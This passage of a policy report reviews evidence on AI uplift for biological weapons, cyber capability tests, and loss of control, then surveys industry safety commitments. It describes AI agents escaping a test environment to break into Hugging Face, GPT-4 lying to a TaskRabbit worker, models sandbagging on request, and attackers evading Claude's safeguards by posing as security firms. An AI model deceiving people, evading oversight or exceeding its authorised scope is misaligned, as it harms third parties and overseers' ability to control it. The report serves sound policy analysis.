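With only four internet-only teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from access to a model. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams probably mattered more. They also ran three extra teams, all with a model. Two whose members knew little about biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, which was skilled at getting round safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all. However, fewer experts judged its plan, and those experts skipped the group discussion that had lowered other teams' scores. Judging by its chat logs, the team seems to have succeeded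 mainly by reading scientific papers carefully.

One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. The result therefore reflects the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to RAND's broader conclusion that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, pointing out that the teams had only written plans.

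OpenAI ran a larger trial, published that same month as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five questions about different stages of making a biological threat, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

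On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI used a stricter threshold for significance because it was testing many differences at once, which makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the increase in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

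The biologists got more from GPT-4 than the students did, but OpenAI had given them a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. There is no way to tell how much of the gap came from expertise and how much from the refusals.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which was fair for the tasks it tested. It also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than expected, and suggested that laboratory access and expertise were the more likely bottlenecks. It could not say how large a gain would be dangerous, because no one knows how a one-point improvement in a written answer would translate into real attacks.

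### Stronger results on paper from 2025

Later models gave people clearer help with planning. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its newest model had helped novices somewhat in a small study, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Two months later, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters meant to block help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Opus 4 as the first model released with these safeguards. The decision came 22 months after Amodei's testimony but did not confirm his forecast, because Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections. The company adopted them because it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

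Anthropic had also run controlled trials in which people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. On a separate test about solving problems in virology experiments, Claude went within a year from below to comfortably above the level of experts answering questions in their own specialities. By 2025, it was much harder to dismiss the models as too unreliable to be useful.

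These were a company's tests of its own product, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tasks that people did on a computer ("in silico"). Novices with models often performed as well as experts or better, and the models' safeguards did little to hinder them. The second finding matters for Amodei's condition, because safeguards can exist without being effective.

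There is much less evidence on chemical weapons, and none of the controlled trials described here covered them. In 2023, Amodei only suspected that similar misuse might be possible in chemistry. Anthropic later said it had focused on biology because a virus can spread far beyond its first victims.

### The laboratory trial

Even with a good written plan, a novice might not be able to do the physical work. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory study with eight people and found no uplift from AI. Surprisingly, everyone did well, including those with only the internet. The tasks were fairly basic, but the result raised some doubt about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

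A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience a series of tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The others could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including search engines' AI summaries. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no instructor. Staff judged their samples without knowing which group had produced them.

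| Result | With models | Internet only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks, the main measure | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure. They may have helped with growing cells, and people with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times as likely, so it included the possibility that models reduced the chance of success.

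That range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect on ordinary novices, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

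Specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated both how many novices would succeed in the trial and how much the models would help. They had predicted that 12 per cent would succeed without models and 27 per cent with them. Participants who used the models became less convinced of their value as the weeks went by, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches more than reading about it.

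Hong and colleagues removed some difficulties that real attackers would face. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, and they split the work into separate tasks. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more skill with AI or a better model.

### Non-novel and novel weapons

By 2026, Anthropic had divided its chemical and biological thresholds into two levels. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but below CB-2.

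The concern about well-resourced attackers is a change from 2023, when people worried mostly about amateurs. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model released in 2026, gave limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't make biological or chemical weapons. A skilled team already has a laboratory and can check a model's answers, so it may be better able to use them.

The CB-2 result is harder to interpret because Anthropic changed the wording of the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new version, a model reaches the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold appears to be higher, so a model that stays below it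 might still have crossed the old one.

Amodei was therefore broadly right about knowledge and planning. Within the three years he gave, models became much better at supplying expert information, and his own company was treating them as capable of helping with existing weapons. But he had warned that models might fill in *all* the missing pieces, and nobody has shown that they can do this for a novice in a laboratory. The best direct test, at the very start of that period, found no clear effect.

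### Why the trial and the precautions are compatible

Hong and colleagues gave participants access to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safeguards a few weeks earlier. Their assessment of the model may seem incompatible with Anthropic's.

Researchers running a conventional trial assume that a model makes no difference unless there is strong evidence that it does. Anthropic's policy instead requires extra protection until the company can show that a model is safely below the threshold. When the evidence is inconclusive, a researcher can correctly report no significant effect while a developer correctly says that it cannot rule one out. A plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 is compatible with both statements.

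Anthropic's trials and Hong's study also examined different parts of the problem. Anthropic's trials showed large gains in written plans, while Hong's participants struggled with the physical work, and both can be true of the same model. The 2026 system cards cover newer models that Hong and colleagues could not have tested.

The stakes also justify acting before the evidence is complete. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a model provides dangerous uplift, *D* is the harm that safeguards would then be expected to prevent, and *C* is the cost of the safeguards. A developer should add them when

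$p \times D > C$

If *D* is a pandemic, even a small *p* can be enough. OpenAI similarly warned in 2024 that ordinary statistical tests guard mainly against false alarms, although missing a real danger could be much worse.

This reasoning could justify almost any restriction if taken too far, because someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. A precautionary decision is also weak evidence that the danger is real, since a company can make one without having found any uplift in a laboratory. Legitimate users, such as biologists trying to develop vaccines, also bear some of the burden. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's filters were stricter than it would like and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

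## Offensive cyber capability and loss of human control

The other two examples in the US definition of a dual-use foundation model are automated hacking and the evasion of human control. In 2023 these looked like separate problems, because a criminal or foreign state would direct the hacking, while a model that evaded control would act against its operators. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved both hacking and evasion of control.

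### Three kinds of help with hacking

Hacking takes place on computers, so a model connected to the right tools can carry out its own advice, whereas someone who gets advice on making a biological weapon still has to do the laboratory work. The danger depends on the kind of help the model gives.

The simplest offensive cyber use of a language model is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or open harmful files. A model can write fluent messages for thousands of people and adapt each one to the victim's job. The attacker needs very little technical skill. Nearly any good language model can do this, so testing for phishing, like testing for disinformation, does not help identify the few most dangerous models.

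Models can also save a skilled attacker time by writing routine code, explaining unfamiliar software or sorting stolen files. An expert can usually spot a wrong answer, so even an unreliable model is useful. This kind of help mostly lets existing groups attack more targets.

Automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities is a more serious risk. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do things its owner does not allow, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. A "zero-day" is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A fully automated system would find a flaw, write an exploit and use it without a person guiding each step. Skilled hackers are scarce, but an attacker with such a system could launch as many attacks as their computing budget allowed.

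The 2023 White House executive order gives "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets as its cyber example. A model that wrote perfect phishing messages but could not find software flaws would not fit that example.

### What officials expected in 2023

In Annex B, the UK government expected AI to make intrusions faster and larger by helping attackers tailor phishing and copy malware (harmful software). It considered experiments in finding vulnerabilities and avoiding detection "significantly less mature", and thought criminals were less likely to succeed in creating new kinds of malware by 2025. These views are consistent with its estimate of a roughly 30 per cent chance that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025.

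Tests from the time support this caution. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in late 2023 succeeded less than 9 per cent of the time at apprentice-level cyber tasks, those suited to someone with up to about a year's experience.

The July commitments acknowledged that cyber capabilities can also help defenders, and Annex B forecast better digital defences. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, applied this idea in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams compete to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws automatically.

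Finding a software flaw takes the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Defenders have some advantages, because they can study their own source code and a single repair can protect every customer. But an attacker needs only one open flaw, and a hospital may run old software for months after the maker issues a repair. Better models could therefore make software safer in the long run and still help attackers in the meantime.

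Cyber capability was harder to restrict than knowledge of dangerous viruses because leaving virology papers out of the training data would mainly affect virologists, while a model that could not recognise faulty code would be less useful to almost every programmer. Restricting who could use the most advanced cyber capabilities was more practical than removing them.

### Test results from 2023 to 2026

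The institute uses "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. These tasks mostly test one skill at a time. The institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to complete a long sequence of steps.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

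| Models tested | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2023 | Apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% success |
| Best models up to October 2025 | Apprentice-level tasks | About 50% success |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025 | 73% success |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 32-step network attack | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
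| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 32-step network attack | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 32-step network attack | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the improvement from three to six may be partly luck. The newer version also finished a second range that the earlier version had never finished, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

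The institute also estimates how long a task, measured by the time an expert would need, a model can complete reliably. If that length is $h_0$ at the start and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}$

In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that autonomous AI cyber capability was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. Three months later, it lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

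The trend is clear, though its exact rate is uncertain. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of the model's abilities. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

The ranges were also easier to attack than many real networks. Testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the system, and testers did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly defended business networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

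### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers had already used a model to carry out much of a real operation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

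The group's operators chose the targets. Claude then explored the networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. People approved the move from exploration to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

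That percentage measures effort, which is a poor guide to importance, because the few minutes of human work included the decisions that made the operation espionage. Claude's output also included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check it. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms and dividing the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. This worked because attackers and defenders need the same skill. Security firms also ask models to probe networks, and a single request may not show whether the network's owner has agreed.

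The account comes from Anthropic alone, and the company did not name the victims. Reporting that a hostile group had used its product was embarrassing for Anthropic, which is a reason to believe the basic story, but the report also made Claude look capable. Anthropic suggested that less experienced groups may now be able to run attacks of this size. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because the group was well resourced and professionally organised.

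On this evidence, the Annex B forecast was right. By the end of 2025, a model could carry out most of a real attack, but people still chose the targets and made the main decisions. One outcome cannot show whether 30 per cent was a better estimate than 10 or 45. The officials' description of vulnerability discovery as immature was out of date within about two years, by which time Claude was finding and exploiting flaws in real networks.

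### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to model capabilities, includes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

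On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a coming model called Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the level. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The September decision was based on positive results as well as caution. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits.

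These tests used stronger targets than the institute's ranges, but breaking a browser is different from getting through a whole organisation while its security staff are watching. OpenAI's published results concern finding and exploiting flaws more than planning and carrying out an entire attack. OpenAI was also testing its own product.

OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, and OpenAI relies on monitoring and other filters to catch some of those.

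### Defining loss of control

The last example in the White House definition is a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The order does not explain these words further, but in ordinary usage, people control a model if they can direct, restrict and stop it. They have oversight if they can see enough of what it is doing to know when to step in. Deception gives them a false belief, such as that a model could not have passed a test it failed on purpose. Obfuscation makes the truth hard to find, for example by burying an action in thousands of lines of records.

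The definition of a dual-use model concerns what a model could do, so a model might qualify before it had ever evaded human control. The example of evading control covers only deception and concealment, so it leaves out a model that openly ignored an instruction to stop. Such a model could still qualify under the executive order's general wording about serious risks to security.

The companies had agreed in July 2023 to test for self-replication, which the AI Security Institute describes as a model creating new copies of itself without an explicit prompt to do so. The model would have to obtain its own weights, find computers to run them on, probably pay for those computers, and keep the copies running without anyone noticing. If its operators then shut down the original, they would still have to find the copies.

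A model could replicate itself or deceive its overseers without doing both. Hacking skill helps with each, because a model that can break into computers may be able to steal computing power or disable the software that monitors it.

### ARC's test of GPT-4

ARC's test, which OpenAI described in March 2023, was an early attempt by an outside group to look for these abilities in a leading model. GPT-4 proved ineffective at copying itself, but in a well-known episode it deceived a person. It needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the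 worker gave it the answer.

The episode showed that a language model could produce a useful lie nobody had scripted, which suggests that deception would not be the hard part of escaping oversight. It did not show GPT-4 evading control, because ARC had set the task and could read the model's reasoning, and the worker was not responsible for supervising it. Telling one lie is also much easier than hiding from a developer for weeks.

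### The dispute in 2023

People who thought the risk speculative could cite ARC's result. The chairs' summary from Bletchley, published by the UK government, describes the AI systems of the time as relatively easy to control. They needed human prompting, usually failed at long-term planning and could do little in the real world. Participants were also unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded human oversight.

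The civil-society groups that wrote to Sunak also objected to prioritizing speculative risks over present harms. A possible danger in a future model is also hard to disprove, because reassuring tests of today's model can still leave doubt about the next one.

Those who wanted early testing based their case on that uncertainty. According to the same summary, there was not enough evidence to rule out a future threat to human existence, and future models were likely to improve in the areas where weakness made current ones easy to control. Testing that began only after a model could escape would be too late to prevent it. Shevlane and colleagues had argued in May for tests that would warn developers before a model became dangerous.

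The two sides were partly answering different questions. A person could reasonably doubt that a model would escape control and still think that someone should check, especially since testing one model is a very small burden compared with pausing the whole industry. The summary did raise the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier development, which was much harder to justify on the evidence of 2023, when the best outside test had found that the model lacked the abilities it would need to escape.

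The case for testing looks stronger in hindsight. The AI Security Institute tested models on simplified versions of tasks involved in self-replication, such as buying computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of these tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

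The institute still thought these models unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in order without being detected. Some models could deliberately underperform on a test when researchers told them to. These abilities had grown quickly, but by the end of 2025 the institute had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously and had not caught any deliberately underperforming without being told to.

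### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model with tools that let it take a series of actions by itself. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards because it believed the test environment was isolated from the internet.

According to WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the agents, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had escaped without human direction. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and suspected an AI agent, but did not learn until several days later that it was OpenAI's.

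Early accounts suggested that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, but METR, the independent testing organisation that grew out of ARC's evaluation team, later found that roughly 700 had. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

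OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's own investigation, reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the agents' message board but decided the test did not need to stop. The agents also reached a customer of another technology company, Modal Labs, and an account at an unnamed service.

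### Misuse, accident or loss of control

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, rejects the idea that the agents went rogue. He told WVPE that switching off safeguards was "a human decision" and that the system had followed its instructions, which called for complex attacks. He also thinks describing the agents as independent takes some of the blame off OpenAI. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, emphasised that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. He called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations.

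The agents' break-in at another company is hard to call misuse, because no one wanted it to happen. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack only inside the test, whereas the spies who used Claude intended the harm.

"Accident" describes OpenAI's part in the incident well. OpenAI set up an environment that was less isolated than it thought, gave powerful agents an aggressive task and did not act on an alarm. Investigators of an explosion at a chemical plant would look for similar mistakes. The word fits the agents' part less well because, unlike chemicals, they got around a barrier to reach something useful on the other side. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers had intended.

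OpenAI later ran a test that helps distinguish between these explanations. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets outside the assignment. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. If the instructions alone explained the behaviour, both models should have acted much alike, so something about the models themselves evidently mattered. Astra's result is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI based the test on an incident it already knew about, and the AI Security Institute notes that models can sometimes tell a test from real use.

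The intrusion was therefore a loss of control in the plain sense that, for a time, the agents were doing something their operators had not authorised and did not know about. It was much less severe than the worst case people debated in 2023, since OpenAI and Hugging Face contained it. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they were seeking freedom for its own sake or had set out to copy themselves across the internet.

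The labels overlap because misuse describes what a person intended, accident describes what went wrong, and loss of control describes who was directing the system. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, so choosing a single label would hide part of the cause. Officials who called it only an accident might ask for better isolation and faster responses to alarms, while those who called it only loss of control might concentrate on training and overlook the staff who let the test continue.

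The 2023 definition listed hacking and evasion of control as separate examples, and a company could have assigned them to separate teams for testing. At OpenAI, the agents' hacking skill allowed them to escape. OpenAI now plans for both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and applies protections against unauthorised actions during development as well as after release.

The timing of the incident is harder to fit into the 2023 approach. The Bletchley participants wanted developers to test models in secure environments so that dangerous ones would not reach the public. Here the test caused the harm, and one of the models involved had not been released. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion, but it had reduced those safeguards to measure what the agents could do. A rule that applied only at a model's release would have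 come too late to protect Hugging Face.

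## What companies promised: testing, disclosure and safety frameworks

In July 2023, seven companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test certain new models they planned to release to the public. They promised much less about what a model might do inside the company, where OpenAI's agents escaped three years later. By the end of 2023, the UK government, Anthropic and OpenAI had each described a broader approach, in which a company decides in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without extra safeguards.

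### The eight commitments

| Commitment | What the companies promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Testing by staff and outside experts | Which results should stop a release |
| Information sharing | To set up or join a forum on safety | What to tell governments, and when |
| Security of weights | To protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | How strong the protection should be |
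| Outside reporting of flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes for people who find problems | Legal protection for those people |
| Identifying AI content | Watermarks or other labels for sound and images | Text |
| Public reports | An account of each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests | How much to publish about dangerous abilities |
| Research on societal risks | Work on bias, privacy and child safety | How much work is enough |
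| Society's greatest challenges | Support for AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | How much support is enough |

The red-teaming promise was the most detailed. The companies agreed to examine whether a model made weapons easier to design, develop, acquire or use. They also agreed to test for the other dangers on the White House list, including hacking and bias. The White House text says hacking abilities "might be appropriate to include in a system", so companies did not have to remove any they found.

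Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies never explained how test results would affect the decision to release a model. The companies did not promise to brief senior managers on the results, or to let outside experts test the final version of a model, which ARC had been unable to do with GPT-4. The White House's introduction described a duty to make products safe before release, but none of the eight commitments made safety a condition of release. A company could therefore have released a model after finding that it helped people make weapons, without breaking its red-teaming promise.

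The information-sharing commitment was weaker than its title, which refers to sharing "among companies and governments". In the detailed text, the companies committed only to set up or join a forum that "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new risks and ways around safeguards, so a company could comply by joining and sharing very little. Still, White House support may have eased the worry, mentioned by Ee and O'Brien, that antitrust law might discourage competitors from cooperating on safety.

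To encourage outsiders to report flaws, the companies borrowed the bug bounty from the software industry. A company pays people who privately report a flaw, so that it can fix the flaw before criminals use it. The White House text usefully extends this to "unsafe behaviors", such as a model explaining something it should refuse to explain. But researchers who try to make a model fail may violate the company's terms of use, and the companies did not promise to refrain from acting against them.

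The public reports were to include safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could hold back details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception makes sense, since a full account of how a model helped with a virus might help an attacker. However, each company alone decided when the exception applied. The companies did not promise to disclose training compute or data, so a report that omitted both, as OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did, would have been acceptable in that respect.

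The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Trump's 2025 cancellation of Biden's executive order did not undo them.

### The models that counted

The July commitments on red-teaming, weight security, bounties and public reports applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. More general promises, such as supporting safety research, did not have this limit.

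Meta released Llama 2 three days before the July commitments were announced, and anyone who accepted its licence could download the weights. The commitments did not cover Llama 2, which was already out, and would not have covered it even if Meta had waited a week, because it was weaker than GPT-4. Meta did red-team the model and publish a long paper about it, but the commitments would not have required either. They also gave no guidance on whether Meta should have published the weights. Ee and O'Brien note that the companies agreed to release weights "only when intended", without explaining how to make that decision.

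Eight more companies signed in September. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Most of them were unlikely to build anything stronger than GPT-4, so they would have had almost no obligations under the July wording. The White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Llama 2 would have counted under the new wording because it was better than Meta's previous model, but Meta had signed the July version.

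The commitments are harder to apply to a specialised model, such as one that a company fine-tunes on virology papers until it is better than GPT-4 at virology and worse at most other things. Neither version of the commitments explains how to measure "overall" power, but an average would hide the danger. A model that scores 95 in biology and 50 in nine other subjects averages 54.5, so it looks much less powerful than a general model that scores 70 in all ten. The virology model would fall outside both wordings, although it might be the one that most needs testing.

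The promises were limited to "overall more powerful" models because a new general model is more likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before, and because it would be wasteful to make every company hire weapons experts before updating a customer-service chatbot. But overall power was a poor way to identify dangerous models. A company can also make an old model more dangerous by giving it new tools.

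### The Frontier Model Forum, DEF CON and the G7 code

Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing good safety practices and supporting standard tests. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored companies on their promises. The Forum gave its members an obvious way to meet the information-sharing commitment, and it has since published technical reports on implementing safety frameworks. But its members are the companies whose conduct is in question, and it has no public authority over them.

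In August, the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas hosted a public red-teaming event with White House support. More than 2,000 people each had less than an hour at a laptop to try to make chatbots from eight companies break their own rules, for example by revealing a hidden credit card number or stating something false as fact. A crowd like this is good at finding ordinary flaws because its members try things that a small team of specialists would not think of. It is much less suited to weapons testing, which needs experts, time and some privacy.

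The White House had also promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct, and the G7 governments issued one on 30 October. Wang and colleagues count 11 commitments in it, including ones on risk management, data protection, technical standards and transparency reports. They note that companies have signed some national commitments but not the code. This makes the code less useful for holding any particular company to account, though it did give governments outside the United States a common list to work from.

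### Britain's menu

On 27 October, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out nine things a frontier AI company might do. Six closely follow the July commitments: testing, reporting, security, a way for outsiders to report flaws, labels for AI content, and research on risks. The government added monitoring for misuse, control of training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which means tightening safeguards as models become more capable. Controlling training data could include removing material likely to make a model dangerous, much as Soice and colleagues had proposed for virology papers.

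The government called the guide a "potential menu" for a very small number of leading companies and said it was not mandating any combination of policies. It had asked the companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and the guide was meant to help readers understand and compare them. The guide was modest, but it gave outsiders a checklist. A journalist or a member of parliament could use it to ask a company why its policy had no plan for dealing with misuse, for example.

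Some of the British guidance was much more specific than the White House commitments. It advised companies to give outside evaluators enough time, a secure way to fine-tune the model and, where possible, a version without safeguards. It also advised them to report serious incidents and near misses to the authorities, including incidents with systems they had not yet deployed. But because the guidance was a list of options, a company could claim to follow it while doing only the easier things, such as publishing a description of a model, and not the harder ones, such as stopping its training.

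### Responsible capability scaling, step by step

Imagine a company that is about to train a new model and worries that it might help people make biological weapons.

The company assesses the risks before it trains the model. It tests earlier or smaller models to see how quickly their knowledge of biology improves with size, consults biosecurity experts and considers the benefits as well as the dangers. It repeats the assessment during training, before release and whenever it makes a substantial change, such as giving the model new tools. The British guide recommends starting this early because someone could steal a dangerous model, or its internal use could cause harm, before the company releases it.

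Next, the company sets a threshold. The British government wanted thresholds based on observations specific enough for several people with the same information to agree on whether a model had crossed them. "Too dangerous" is too vague, because people could disagree about whether a model fits the description. The company might instead run a controlled trial, and decide that the model crosses the threshold if novices using it produce workable plans twice as often as novices with only the internet. Since abilities can improve between tests, it might also set a lower warning level, perhaps one and a half times as often, and start preparing when the model reaches that.

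The company also decides in advance what it will do if the model crosses the threshold. It might require stronger security around the weights before continuing training, and filters for dangerous requests before release. Once these are in place, it assesses the remaining risk, because the filters may not work as well as it hoped. It should try small or reversible releases before large or irreversible ones, such as publishing the weights.

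If the model does cross the threshold, the company informs the relevant government authorities and tells them which safeguards it proposes. It informs them again before release, after it has put the safeguards in place and reassessed the risk. Under the British guide, the company does not need the authorities' permission to go ahead at either point.

Finally, the company must be ready to pause. If the safeguards are missing when the model crosses the threshold, it stops training or restricts access to a model already in use. Pausing is easier if the company has warned customers that they might lose access and has made plans for them. Without that preparation, it is more likely to find reasons to keep a popular product running.

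The main advantage of this procedure is that companies set the threshold before they have spent heavily on a model and before they know whether it will exceed that threshold. But the procedure is only as reliable as the test, and the British government thought it unlikely that anyone could yet define tests that would reliably detect every risk. It advised companies to consider other evidence too, such as forecasts and unexpected findings. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the discretion that the threshold was supposed to remove.

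### Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks

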